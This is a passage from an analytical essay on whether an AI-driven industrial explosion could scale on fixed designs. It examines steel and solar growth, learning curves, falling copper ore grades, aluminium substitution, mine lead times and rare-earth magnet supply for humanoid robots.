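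Using older chips would still leave some delays, because their factories are also complicated and slow to build, and AI processors need large amounts of memory from other specialised plants. A chip shortage could therefore slow the first few years of an industrial explosion, when robot makers would compete with data centres for the same supply.

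## Whether industries have grown a hundredfold on unchanged designs

If the objection from scale is right, industries that have grown enormously should have needed new designs to do so. World steel output has grown about 65-fold since 1900, and yearly production of solar panels has grown at least 350-fold since 2005. Both industries kept changing their methods as they grew. But firms adopt a better method whenever it is more profitable, even if the old one would still work. The changes therefore support the objection only if the industries could not have kept growing without them, even at a higher cost.

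### Steel since 1900

The world made roughly 28 million tonnes of steel in 1900. According to *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), the yearbook of the industry association worldsteel, output was 189 million tonnes in 1950 and 1,849 million in 2025. From 1900 to 2025, output doubled about every 21 years on average.

Most steel starts as pig iron, the carbon-rich metal from a blast furnace, and steelmakers burn off most of the carbon. In 1900 they did this in Bessemer converters and open-hearth furnaces. A Bessemer converter blew air through the molten iron and finished a batch in about twenty minutes, but it could melt little scrap, and nitrogen from the air made the steel brittle. An open hearth heated a shallow pool of metal for most of a working day. It made better steel and could use plenty of scrap, so it became the main process early in the twentieth century.

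Basic oxygen furnaces, which an Austrian steelworks first used commercially in 1952, blow in pure oxygen instead of air and finish a batch in under an hour. They produced 69% of the world's steel in 2025. Electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, produced 30%.

Steelmakers could have kept growing without the oxygen furnace, but they would have needed many more open hearths, and more fuel and workers to run them. They had already expanded this way between 1950 and 1960, when output rose by 84% and few plants had oxygen furnaces. In 2025, Ukraine still made 43% of its steel without oxygen or electric furnaces, presumably in open hearths. The electric furnace wasn't indispensable either, because open hearths could also melt scrap. The world would still have had steel without the open hearth, but its absence would have done more harm, because builders and engineers would have had to use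 brittle steel for longer.

Ironmaking changed much less. Blast furnaces are centuries older than the Bessemer converter, and they still produced nearly all of the 1.27 billion tonnes of pig iron made in 2025. The main alternative, which removes the oxygen from ore without melting it, produced 153 million tonnes of iron. Modern blast furnaces are far larger and burn less fuel per tonne than those of 1900, but their basic design is recognisably the same.

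### Solar panels since 2005

Solar has grown much faster. Manufacturers made less than 2 gigawatts of panels in 2005 (a gigawatt is a billion watts, here the panels' output in full sun). ITRPV (2026), an annual roadmap that panel makers and their suppliers compile, puts shipments at 706 gigawatts in 2025. It puts cumulative shipments at 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2003 and 3,178 at the end of 2025, so the total doubled ten times in 22 years, or once every 2.2 years. Few large industries have come closer to the pace that Binder calculates for an automated economy, though solar firms could buy their glass, aluminium and electricity from an economy that was growing far more slowly.

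The standard solar cell changed twice in this period. Most cells in 2005 had a plain layer of aluminium across the back. Manufacturers replaced these with PERC cells, which have an extra coating that reduces losses at the back surface, and then with TOPCon cells, which have a very thin layer of oxide between the silicon and the metal contacts. Kaizuka (2026) reports that PERC was still the main type in 2023 and that TOPCon became the majority in 2024. By 2025 TOPCon had about three-quarters of the market. So an industry making around 700 gigawatts a year replaced its main product in about two years, although laboratories had developed the new cell well before that.

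The solar industry's growth did not depend on its switch from PERC to TOPCon panels. TOPCon panels convert 23.5% of sunlight into electricity and PERC panels convert 21.7%, so an industry that had stayed with PERC would have needed about 8% more panel area for the same power.

Better ways of cutting silicon mattered more. Cell makers slice wafers from a block of very pure silicon, and the saw turns some of the block into dust. They switched from wires fed with a gritty slurry to wires coated with diamond, which waste less silicon and can cut thinner wafers. Figures in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) imply that a panel needed about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2001 and 6 grams in 2012. ITRPV's figures imply roughly 2 grams in 2025.

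With the methods of 2001, the panels shipped in 2025 would have needed about 11 million tonnes of purified silicon instead of about 1.4 million. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so the problem would have been cost rather than scarcity. In 2001, the silicon alone cost 56 cents per watt, more than six times the 2025 price of a finished panel. The industry could have built eight times as many silicon plants, but it would have had far fewer customers.

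Silver supports the objection best. Manufacturers print silver lines on each cell to collect the current. ITRPV estimates that the panels made in 2025 contained 7,244 tonnes of silver, or about 10 milligrams per watt, which was 21% of the world's supply that year. pv magazine's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026) gives a lower figure of 186.6 million ounces (about 5,800 tonnes), or 17% of supply. At 48 milligrams per watt, the 2025 panels would have used the whole year's supply. Cells made in 2005 probably contained more than that, so manufacturers could not have produced exact copies of them at the 2025 scale without a much larger silver supply.

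Manufacturers avoided the problem by printing thinner lines and changing the silver paste, and some now replace part of the silver with copper. These changes are modest, but growth depended on them. Newer cells do not always use less silver, however. Manufacturers adopted TOPCon because it was more efficient than PERC, even though it uses more silver per watt.

### Learning curves

In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production, meaning everything the industry has ever made, doubles. This pattern is called a learning curve, or Wright's law after the engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aeroplanes in 1936. If a unit costs *C*₀ when the industry has made *x*₀ units, then its cost after *x* units is

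*C* = *C*₀ × (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*w*)

where *w* measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*).

ITRPV finds that the price of solar panels fell by 26% per doubling between 1976 and 2025, so 2^(−*w*) is 0.74 and *w* is about 0.43. At that rate, a $100 panel would cost $74 after one doubling, $55 after two and $5 after ten. Earlier studies estimated a fall of about 20% per doubling, which would leave the price at $11 after ten.

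The curve is good news for anyone who expects fast growth, because each doubling makes the next one cheaper. It is awkward for the idea of growth by copying, because much of the saving comes from changing the thing that is supposedly being copied. Kavlak and colleagues traced the fall in the cost of a solar panel from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012 to its causes:

| Cause | Share of the fall in cost, 1980–2012 |
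|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% |
| Lower price of silicon | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% |
| Larger factories | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because another factor raised costs.)

Larger factories contributed more to the savings over time and accounted for 36% of the fall in cost after 2001, as a typical plant grew from 13 megawatts a year to 1,000. A company can save money this way without a new type of cell, but a factory 75 times as large is not really a copy of the old one.

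Solar power became cheaper through many innovations rather than a single breakthrough. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 innovations since 1970 that affected the cost of solar power, about half of them in the panels. Many came from other industries, such as a method of growing silicon crystals that chip makers already used. Solar firms usually had to adapt what they borrowed.

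Costs can also fall while the product stays the same. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in how factories built a fixed design of aeroplane. Ford built roughly ten thousand Model Ts in 1909 and nearly two million in 1923, and their cost followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). So output of the car grew more than a hundredfold with its basic design almost unchanged. Ford did change the factory, introducing the moving assembly line in 1913.

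### Would growth speed up?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and five alternatives on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law to the early years of a technology's data, used it to forecast the later years, and measured the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much the industry produces, did almost as well.

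Even good laws gave rough forecasts. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. Their range for 2030 was 0.4 to 11 cents.

The technologies also improved at very different speeds. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar used these data and others to estimate how many times output must double before cost halves. The last column of the table shows their estimates converted into the fall in cost each time output doubles.

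| Sector | Doublings of output needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

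They don't trust the figure for robots, which comes from an investment firm that did not publish its raw data.

Davidson and Hadshar then reason that if robots became twice as easy to make, the same stock of robots could make twice as many new ones each year, so the growth rate would double. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

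Suppose the first doubling takes a year. At a constant rate, nine doublings, or roughly 500-fold growth, would take nine years. They would take seven years if the doubling time halved after every five doublings, just over five years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75) if it halved after every three, and just under two years if it halved after each one.

This is a large effect, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller one. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower progress in factories or infrastructure could hold back the rest of the economy. Construction delays would also reduce the gain, as they did in the one-industry model described earlier. Some of the historical savings came from using fewer workers, which would save little once robots had made labour cheap.

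Three rows of the table (farming, the whole economy and computer chips) also rely on a study that measured cumulative research spending instead of output. To apply them to robots, Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. That assumption is plausible if AI does the research, but it means these rows don't estimate what happens when an economy only copies its existing designs.

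Learning curves cannot continue forever. When Davidson and Hadshar extend them over a billionfold increase in robots, their middle estimate of the doubling time is a few hours and their most aggressive is less than a second. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trend in computer chips as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each innovation improves quickly and then levels off as another takes over. If that pattern is typical, the learning curve of an industry that kept its designs fixed would flatten.

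### Whether output drives cost or cost drives output

A learning curve shows that cost fell while output rose, but it doesn't show which caused the other. Research could have made solar panels cheaper, and people could then have bought more of them. Nagy and colleagues show how hard it is to tell the difference. Suppose that cost falls at a rate *m* a year because of research that has nothing to do with output, while cumulative production grows at a rate *g*. Then cost is proportional to e^(−*mt*) and production to e^(*gt*). Eliminating the time *t* gives

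*C* ∝ *x*^(−*m*/*g*)

which is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. So a steadily growing industry can have a perfect learning curve even if it learns nothing from production. In almost all of the 62 datasets, production did grow at a roughly steady rate, which is why Wright's and Moore's laws performed so similarly.

The two laws predict different costs when growth speeds up, as it would in an industrial explosion. Cumulative solar production grew at a continuous rate of about 31% a year after 2003, which, with *w* at 0.43, corresponds to costs falling at about 14% a year. At Binder's rate, the industry would double its cumulative production four times in 4.7 years. Costs would then fall to 30% of their starting level if production causes the savings, but only to 53% if the savings depend on time alone.

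Wartime production offers a better test because governments order weapons when they need them, whether or not prices have fallen. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to progress that would have happened anyway. With the same split, solar costs in the example would fall to about 40% of their starting level. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), the economist William Nordhaus has likewise argued that most estimates of learning are too high because they ignore progress from outside the industry.

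Kavlak and colleagues found that public and private research was the most important cause of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012, though economies of scale became almost as important after 2001. The two are hard to separate, because firms paid for some of the research out of sales, and governments had created much of the market. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that such an analysis misses chance meetings of people and events, and that solar would probably still be expensive without them. If he is right, an industry cannot count on similar savings just because it grows.

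So the learning curve is weaker support for accelerating growth than it looks, though the wartime evidence suggests that about half of the effect is real. How much AI would learn from each unit it built is a separate question, and Binder's estimate does not depend on either.

These records also can't show whether industry could grow a hundredfold on fixed designs. Steelmakers and solar firms never tried to, because better designs kept arriving and refusing them would have been foolish. Without most of the changes, steel or electricity would probably have been more expensive. The exception is silver, which solar firms dealt with by using less of it in much the same cell. But solar firms had 2.2 years per doubling to make such changes, and steelmakers had about two decades. At Binder's rate, steel output would grow as much in seven years as it has since 1900.

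## Falling ore grades and the cost of bulk metals

Companies tend to mine the better deposits first, so a growing industry has to get its metal from poorer and poorer rock. How much this slows growth depends on how fast the effort per tonne of metal rises as the ore gets poorer, and on whether the usual methods eventually stop working.

### From rock to metal

Most copper comes from sulphide ores, in which small grains of copper minerals sit in otherwise worthless rock. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) puts the average ore grade at 0.58%, so a tonne of ore contains about six kilograms of copper. Miners blast the rock, haul it to a mill and grind it fine enough to free the grains. The mill separates out the copper minerals by flotation, in which bubbles carry them to the surface of a tank. This produces a concentrate of 20% to 30% copper, which a smelter and a refinery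 turn into nearly pure metal.

Halving the grade doubles the work of mining and milling per tonne of copper, but the smelter's work stays the same, because it still receives the same concentrate. So if *G* is the grade, the effort *E* per tonne of metal is roughly

*E* = *a* + *b*/*G*

where *a* is the effort of smelting and refining, and *b* depends on the effort of mining and milling a tonne of ore.

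Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, estimated that producing a tonne of copper took 69 gigajoules of energy in the 2010s, at an ore grade of 0.7%. Smelting and refining accounted for about 16 of these. Their figures imply that the energy per tonne, *E*, is about 16 + 37/*G* gigajoules, where *G* is the grade in percent. At a grade of 0.5% this gives 90 gigajoules, close to the 89 they calculated in detail.

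Other researchers have fitted a power law, in which energy use is proportional to *G*^(−*n*), where *G* is the ore grade. Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, found that *n* was 0.60 across 34 metals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78. That would mean that halving the grade raises energy use by about half. But this exponent comes from comparing different metals, such as gold and iron, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the ore of one metal declines. For copper alone, they report an exponent of 0.86, so halving the grade raises energy use by 81%. We would expect an exponent below 1 when the total includes smelting, and it should approach 1 as the ore gets poorer and smelting accounts for a smaller share of the energy.

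Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016), in *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs*, found a much steeper relationship. They collected 191 observations from 28 copper operations, covering only mining and milling. In their best equation, the logarithm of energy use rises with 1/*G* and mine depth. For an open pit 300 metres deep, the equation gives 52 megajoules per kilogram at a grade of 0.5%, 95 at 0.4% and 255 at 0.3%. One reason for a steep rise is that poorer ores often have smaller mineral grains, so mills must grind them more finely.

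The equation is doubtful for low-grade ore. None of the concentrate-producing open pits that Koppelaar and Koppelaar studied used more than about 97 megajoules per kilogram, so the figure for 0.3% ore is far above anything they measured. Boliden's Aitik mine in Sweden works ore of about 0.25%, and Philibert and Arndt rank its greenhouse gas emissions per tonne of copper among the lowest, though clean Swedish electricity contributes to that. For mines that dissolve copper out of the rock with acid instead of milling it, Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant effect of grade.

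In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes an exponent of 1 for the equipment that mines need. This value lies between the two measured results and makes physical sense, because twice as much rock needs about twice as many trucks and mills.

### Copper for a larger economy

Among bulk metals, falling ore grades matter most for copper. By Binder's figures, the average grade fell from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Energy use per tonne of copper hardly changed between the 1930s and the 2010s, because open pits and more efficient power stations made up for the poorer ore. An economy limited to known designs could not count on similar improvements.

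The world has mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Binder therefore assumes that doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would take about another 800 million tonnes. He then estimates the grade of the last ore needed for an economy of a given size and compares it with today's average of 0.5%. The table also shows the copper still to be mined and the energy per tonne, calculated with the formula above.

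| Size of the economy | New copper needed (billion tonnes) | Ore grade | Mining equipment per tonne of copper | Energy per tonne, with smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% (average) | 1 | 90 GJ |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.4 | 116 GJ |
| 5 times | 3.2 | 0.25% | 2.0 | 164 GJ |
| 10 times | 7.2 | 0.15% | 3.3 | 263 GJ |

For the first doubling, these estimates look cautious. Philibert and Arndt expect yearly copper demand to double by 2050, which would take roughly the same 0.8 billion tonnes, but they expect the average grade to fall only to 0.53%. (Their figure is for average ore, whereas Binder's is for the last ore that mines bring into use.) Northey, Mohr and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling future copper ore grade decline based on a detailed assessment*, also suggest the yearly decline may slow. According to Monash University's *After millennia of mining, copper nowhere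 near 'peak'*, researchers there compiled mining companies' own estimates of their deposits and concluded that current technology can reach plenty of copper.

The later rows are much less certain. Binder relies on grade-tonnage curves, which show how much metal exists at each grade, but the curves he cites cover only about 1.8 billion tonnes of copper. The US Geological Survey estimates that known deposits hold 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered ones another 3.5 billion. A fivefold economy would therefore need copper from deposits that nobody has found. A tenfold economy would need more than the whole 5 billion tonnes, if it used copper as we do now. (The Survey counts only copper within 1 to 2.5 kilometres of the surface, depending on the type of deposit.)

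The fivefold economy would mine 0.25% ore, which is no poorer than the ore Aitik already mines, so it would need no new design. But Binder estimates that ordinary milling and flotation are practical only down to a grade of about 0.2%, so the tenfold economy's 0.15% ore would be too poor for existing plants. He acknowledges that his smooth extrapolation probably fails below 0.2%.

Binder cites Calvo and colleagues, who found that ore grades at copper mines in Chile, the largest producer, fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013 while total energy use rose by 46%. With an exponent of 1, that fall in grade would raise energy use per tonne of copper by a third. But the mines also produced more copper, so energy use per tonne rose by less than 46%, and the figures don't show that Binder's rule is too optimistic.

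Many Chilean mines are also in a desert. Philibert and Arndt count 28 desalination plants operating or under construction for the northern mines. They expect these plants to deliver 25,000 litres of water a second by 2028, up from 8,000 now. Supplying water this way is expensive, but it uses a known design.

Recycling would help less than it does today. Scrap now supplies about a third of the copper the world uses. In an economy that doubled every year or two, most equipment would be too new to scrap, so nearly all the copper would have to come from mines.

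### Skinner's barrier

In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, which a mill can separate from the rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside common silicate crystals, and the only way to free them is to break down the rock chemically. Skinner thought there was little copper at grades in between. The grade at which miners would have to switch from ore to ordinary rock is called the mineralogical barrier, and for copper it may be near 0.1%.

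Estimates of the extra cost differ. Binder reports that energy use would rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000, whereas Auping (2014), in *Modelling the Skinner Thesis*, gives Skinner's estimate as about ten times the cost at the same grade. The estimates are compatible if Binder's also allows for the lower grade. Ordinary rock contains roughly 0.006% copper, so producing a tonne of copper takes about 17 times as much rock as it would with 0.1% ore. Multiplying by ten gives a factor of about 170, which is within Binder's range.

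The chemistry is a good reason to expect some such jump, but it is less clear that so little copper exists between the two forms. Auping reports that Gerst tested this in 2008 with production data and found that copper followed a lognormal distribution, a single lopsided hump. But Gerst could not tell whether this was the whole distribution or only the richer of two humps, because miners rarely dig rock poor enough to settle the question. If there is only one hump, costs would rise more gradually and the barrier would matter less.

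Iron and aluminium are too common to have such a barrier. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust and aluminium about 8%, and both are main ingredients of many ordinary minerals rather than rare impurities in them. As the best deposits run out, miners can move to slightly poorer ones, and there is always more ore at the next grade down.

### Iron, aluminium and nickel

Iron ore contains 30% to 65% iron, so getting the same amount of iron from the worst ore takes only about twice as much rock as from the best. Binder estimates that mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times as large, and he thinks geology would not limit the iron supply at any plausible scale.

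That is right for a tenfold economy but too strong for a hundredfold one. Going by the steel figures in the previous section, the world has made about 60 billion tonnes of steel since 1900, or 32 years of output at today's rate. If past iron ore mining also equals 32 years of current output, it came to about 80 billion tonnes, and building a tenfold stock would take another 720 billion. Known resources exceed 800 billion tonnes, so this would use most of them. A hundredfold economy would need about ten times as much ore as those resources contain, so miners would have to work much poorer rock.

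Aluminium comes from bauxite, a weathered rock found near the surface. The world mines about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year and has resources of 55 to 75 billion tonnes. Electricity adds more to the cost of aluminium than bauxite does, since smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal. Clays and some other rocks contain far more aluminium than bauxite deposits do, but hardly anyone extracts it from them at industrial scale.

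Nickel is in a worse position because only 1.7% of it lies in the richest tenth of its resources, compared with 15% to 20% for iron and zinc. Binder expects nickel mines to need 2.5 times as much equipment per tonne if the economy grows fivefold and four times as much if it grows tenfold. He suggests that mining nodules, which are metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed, could keep the cost down. No company had mined them commercially by 2025, so seabed mining is not yet a known design, although Binder thinks the main obstacle is the lack of international rules. Many batteries are already made without nickel, but most stainless steel contains it.

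### Aluminium in place of copper

Since most copper goes into electrical equipment, aluminium is its most important substitute. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to match a copper one, but it weighs half as much because aluminium is much less dense.

Aluminium's lower weight is an advantage in overhead power lines. In a motor or transformer, Binder estimates that the thicker windings make the machine about 1.3 times larger and heavier. Most factories could accept that, but it would be awkward in a robot's wrist. Aluminium also needs different connectors, because its surface oxidises and the joints tend to loosen. Philibert and Arndt list other substitutes for copper, such as plastic for water pipes and optical fibre for telephone cables. Copper could then go mainly to the compact equipment that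 needs it most.

Aluminium can replace copper in cables, so the energy needed to produce aluminium sets a rough limit on how much the energy needed to produce copper matters. Fizaine and Court list 212 gigajoules per tonne for aluminium. Half a tonne, which takes 106 gigajoules, replaces a tonne of copper in a cable. By the formula above, a tonne of copper takes that much energy once the ore grade falls to about 0.4%. Below that grade, aluminium cable would take less energy, though prices and the redesign of equipment also matter.

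A tenfold economy would have enough bauxite to replace its new copper with aluminium. Replacing all 7.2 billion tonnes of copper would take about 3.6 billion tonnes of aluminium, or about 18 billion tonnes of bauxite at five tonnes of ore per tonne of metal. Reserves are 29 billion tonnes, although the economy would also need aluminium for other uses. In a hundredfold economy, the same substitution would take about 200 billion tonnes of bauxite, roughly three times the known resources, so industry would have to learn to extract aluminium from clay on a large scale.

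### What poorer ore does to growth

Binder tested the effect on growth by raising the amount of equipment that mines need per unit of output. Without any increase, the maximum growth rate at emergency utilization was 0.788 a year, not counting construction delays.

| Mines affected | Growth rate with twice the equipment | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
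| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |

He considers it realistic to assume two to three times the equipment for the first group over the first several doublings, and about 1.5 times for the second. He concludes that this would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year and lengthen the doubling time by about a week. (The table implies a reduction closer to 0.01.) The effect is small because all mining makes up about 4% of the supply chain for investment goods, and metal mining is only part of that.

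The result also holds despite the disagreement over exponents. When the grade falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, Binder assumes that effort only doubles, but the equation from Koppelaar and Koppelaar implies that energy use rises about elevenfold. Even if equipment rose elevenfold too, growth would still be about 0.77. Binder leaves out the extra electricity and fuel that mines would buy, but copper production uses only about 0.3% of the world's energy, and would use only about 1% if its energy use per tonne tripled.

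An input can be a small share of costs and still be essential, as wire is to a motor. This is a good objection to many economic arguments about scarcity, but Binder's calculation already accounts for it. His recipes are fixed, so every motor must have its full amount of copper, and no firm can switch to aluminium. He finds a small effect because mines could supply that copper with a modest amount of extra equipment. Allowing substitution would make the effect even smaller.

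The calculation assumes that enough equipment will always produce enough metal, so it ignores the hard limit set by how many copper deposits exist. The figures in the table suggest that equipment needs for copper and the metals grouped with it would have to rise about 400-fold to halve the growth rate. A gradual decline in ore grades could hardly cause such an increase, but having to extract copper from ordinary rock might.

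The limit on recoverable copper would matter in an economy a hundred times the size of today's, which would need about 79 billion tonnes of new copper if it used the metal as we do now. Kesler and Wilkinson estimate that the top 3.3 kilometres of the crust hold 89 billion tonnes of recoverable copper. Philibert and Arndt, who discuss this estimate, doubt that miners will ever extract it all, because present methods can't find most deep deposits and deep mining is hot, dangerous and expensive. The owners of Canada's Kidd Creek mine, which is almost three kilometres deep, dropped a plan to go deeper even though they knew there was more ore below.

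So Binder's small reduction is believable for the first two or three doublings. By the time the economy had grown a hundredfold, it would have to use much less copper per machine or get its copper in ways that no mine uses today.

### Every mine is a new project

A further objection is that each ore body has its own shape, depth and hardness, so a company can't reuse the plan of one mine for the next. Somebody must find each ore body, drill it to measure the grade, and then work out where to dig, how finely to grind the ore and where to put the waste. This is ordinary engineering and needs no inventions, but it takes time.

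Finding ore has also become harder. Philibert and Arndt report that companies are discovering fewer deposits of all metals even though they spend far more on exploration. Companies have probably found most of the deposits near the surface in well-explored countries. Instruments that can detect ore several kilometres down give a blurred picture, and drilling is too expensive without a good idea of where to look.

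A nickel mine takes 13 to 18 years to bring into production and a lithium mine 6 to 9, according to International Energy Agency estimates cited in Green's *Three Non-Economic Challenges Facing the Renewable-Energy Transition*, a report for the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. For large mines, exploration and feasibility studies usually take most of the time, construction takes a few years, and permits can delay both. Expanding mining at a known deposit is quicker but still takes years. Codelco, Chile's state mining company, submitted an environmental assessment for its underground mine at Chuquicamata in 2024 and expects the mine to reach capacity by 2030.

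These times are far too long for growth at Binder's rate. At 0.59 a year, an economy grows about 7,000-fold in fifteen years, so nobody could sensibly plan a mine that far ahead.

Copper reserves of about a billion tonnes exceed the 0.8 billion needed for the first doubling, but extracting it fast enough would be difficult. If the first doubling took four years, as Binder estimates, mines would have to produce about 200 million tonnes a year, nearly nine times what they produce now. The figure could be lower, because much of today's copper is in homes and other things that an automated industry might not need to duplicate. Companies have planned their pits to last for decades, and they have to dig them from the top down.

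The second doubling would take another 1.6 billion tonnes of copper, more than known deposits could supply after the first. Binder expects this doubling to finish about six years after the expansion begins, so explorers would have to find large new deposits and open mines on them within that time, or manufacturers would have to use less copper.

Full automation could shorten most of the stages. Thousands of robotic rigs could drill at once, though they might still not find ore. AI engineers could design many mines in parallel, and construction crews could work around the clock. Governments could choose to speed up permits, but people who live near a proposed mine may object just as strongly when robots run it.

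Iron and aluminium depend much less than copper on new discoveries. At present rates of mining, known resources would last more than 300 years for iron ore and at least 120 for bauxite, compared with 65 to 90 for copper. A fast-growing economy might switch to aluminium long before copper ran short, simply because companies already know where to find the bauxite.

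## Scarce elements in motors, robots and chips

A company that wants more copper can open another copper mine, but many of the elements in motors, batteries and chips have few or no mines of their own because they occur in small amounts in the ores of other metals. Most cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines. Refineries get gallium mainly from aluminium ore, and germanium and indium mainly from zinc ore. The supply of these by-product metals follows the output of their host metals.

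Suppose that mines produce *H* tonnes of the host ore a year, that a share *c* of it is the by-product, and that refineries recover a fraction *r* of this. The supply of the by-product is then

*S* = *r* × *c* × *H*

A higher price can raise *r*, but never above 1. After that, supply grows only if people want more of the host.

If every industry grew tenfold, *H* would too, and the supply of by-products would keep up with demand. Shortages would arise if demand for a by-product grew faster than production of its host, or if industry stopped using the host. Replacing copper with aluminium, for example, would increase gallium production but reduce cobalt production.

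Chip makers depend on helium, a by-product of natural gas. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* describes how a conflict in the Middle East disrupted helium production in Qatar, the largest exporter, and affected chip factories elsewhere. An economy that stopped using natural gas would have to drill specifically for helium.

### Magnets for a billion robots

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals that occur together, in proportions that miners cannot choose. Four of them matter for motors because they are used in the strongest magnets, which are mostly iron, with about 30% neodymium and praseodymium. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep the magnets from losing strength when they get hot.

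IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* reports that these four elements account for half the weight of the rare earths that industry uses, but 96% of their value. Most of the rest is cerium and lanthanum. In 2025, neodymium oxide cost $73 a kilogram, cerium oxide $1.71 and lanthanum oxide $1.00, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly summaries. Dysprosium oxide cost $239 a kilogram (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). A company that mines more ore to get dysprosium therefore also produces a lot of material that is worth very little.

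Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* cites a forecast that 890,000 humanoid robots in 2030 would need about 3,200 tonnes of neodymium magnets, or 3.6 kilograms per robot. Metalnomist's *China’s NdFeB Output Capacity Set for Strong Growth on Rising Demand* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 4 kilograms.

A reasonable estimate of world magnet output in 2024 is roughly 250,000 tonnes. The IEA's projections imply that industry used about 90,000 tonnes of the four magnet elements that year, which would be enough for 300,000 tonnes of magnets, but some of that material went to other uses.

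Dysprosium output is harder to estimate because the Survey's summaries don't list it separately. Myanmar mined about 27,000 tonnes of mixed rare-earth oxides in 2024 and supplied over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium. If dysprosium made up 1% to 4% of those oxides, world output was roughly 700 to 2,700 tonnes. The table assumes 2,000 tonnes. It also assumes that magnets are 3% dysprosium, the middle of Binder's range for heat-resistant magnets. At that share, each robot needs 108 grams.

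| Humanoids | Magnets needed | Years of present magnet output | Dysprosium needed | Years of present dysprosium output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 36,000 tonnes | 0.14 | 1,100 tonnes | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 360,000 tonnes | 1.4 | 11,000 tonnes | 5 |
| 1 billion | 3.6 million tonnes | 14 | 110,000 tonnes | 54 |

In Binder's model, each robot replaces four workers, so a billion robots could do roughly the work of everyone now employed in the world. An economy ten times as large might need ten billion robots. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that ten billion robots would require 186 times the world's yearly magnet output. The head of the same firm later told S&P Global (2026) that they would require more than 100 times that output. The table implies 144 times.

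Making a billion humanoids a year while still supplying other users would require about fifteen times today's magnet production. If it had enough metal, the magnet industry could expand that much in under five years at Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year.

Using robot arms instead of humanoids would relieve the gearbox shortage, but probably not the magnet shortage. *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*, by SMM, a firm that tracks metal prices, assumes 20 kilograms of magnets per industrial robot, more than five times as much as in a humanoid. At that rate, ten million arms would need 200,000 tonnes, most of a year's output. But arms can use heavier motors, because they don't have to carry their own weight around.

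### Mining more and discarding the rest

The simplest way to get more magnet metals is to mine more of the same kind of ore. The world mined 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2025, roughly a quarter of which was magnet metals. The neodymium and praseodymium for a billion humanoids would take about 5 million tonnes of oxides, or 6% of the reserves of more than 85 million tonnes that Johnston reports. Ten billion robots would take about 60%. A hundred billion would need six times the known reserves, though the crust contains much more that nobody can mine profitably today.

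Binder estimates that companies would have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the mass of dysprosium they want. A billion robots would then require 5 to 11 million tonnes of oxides. This is again a modest share of world reserves, but much of those reserves is in rock with very little dysprosium. The best source is ion-adsorption clay, a weathered granite that holds the metals so loosely that miners can wash them out with a salt solution. Most production is in southern China and Myanmar, though Brazil, Madagascar and several other countries also have such clays. The IEA is less certain that production can expand from clays than from other deposits.

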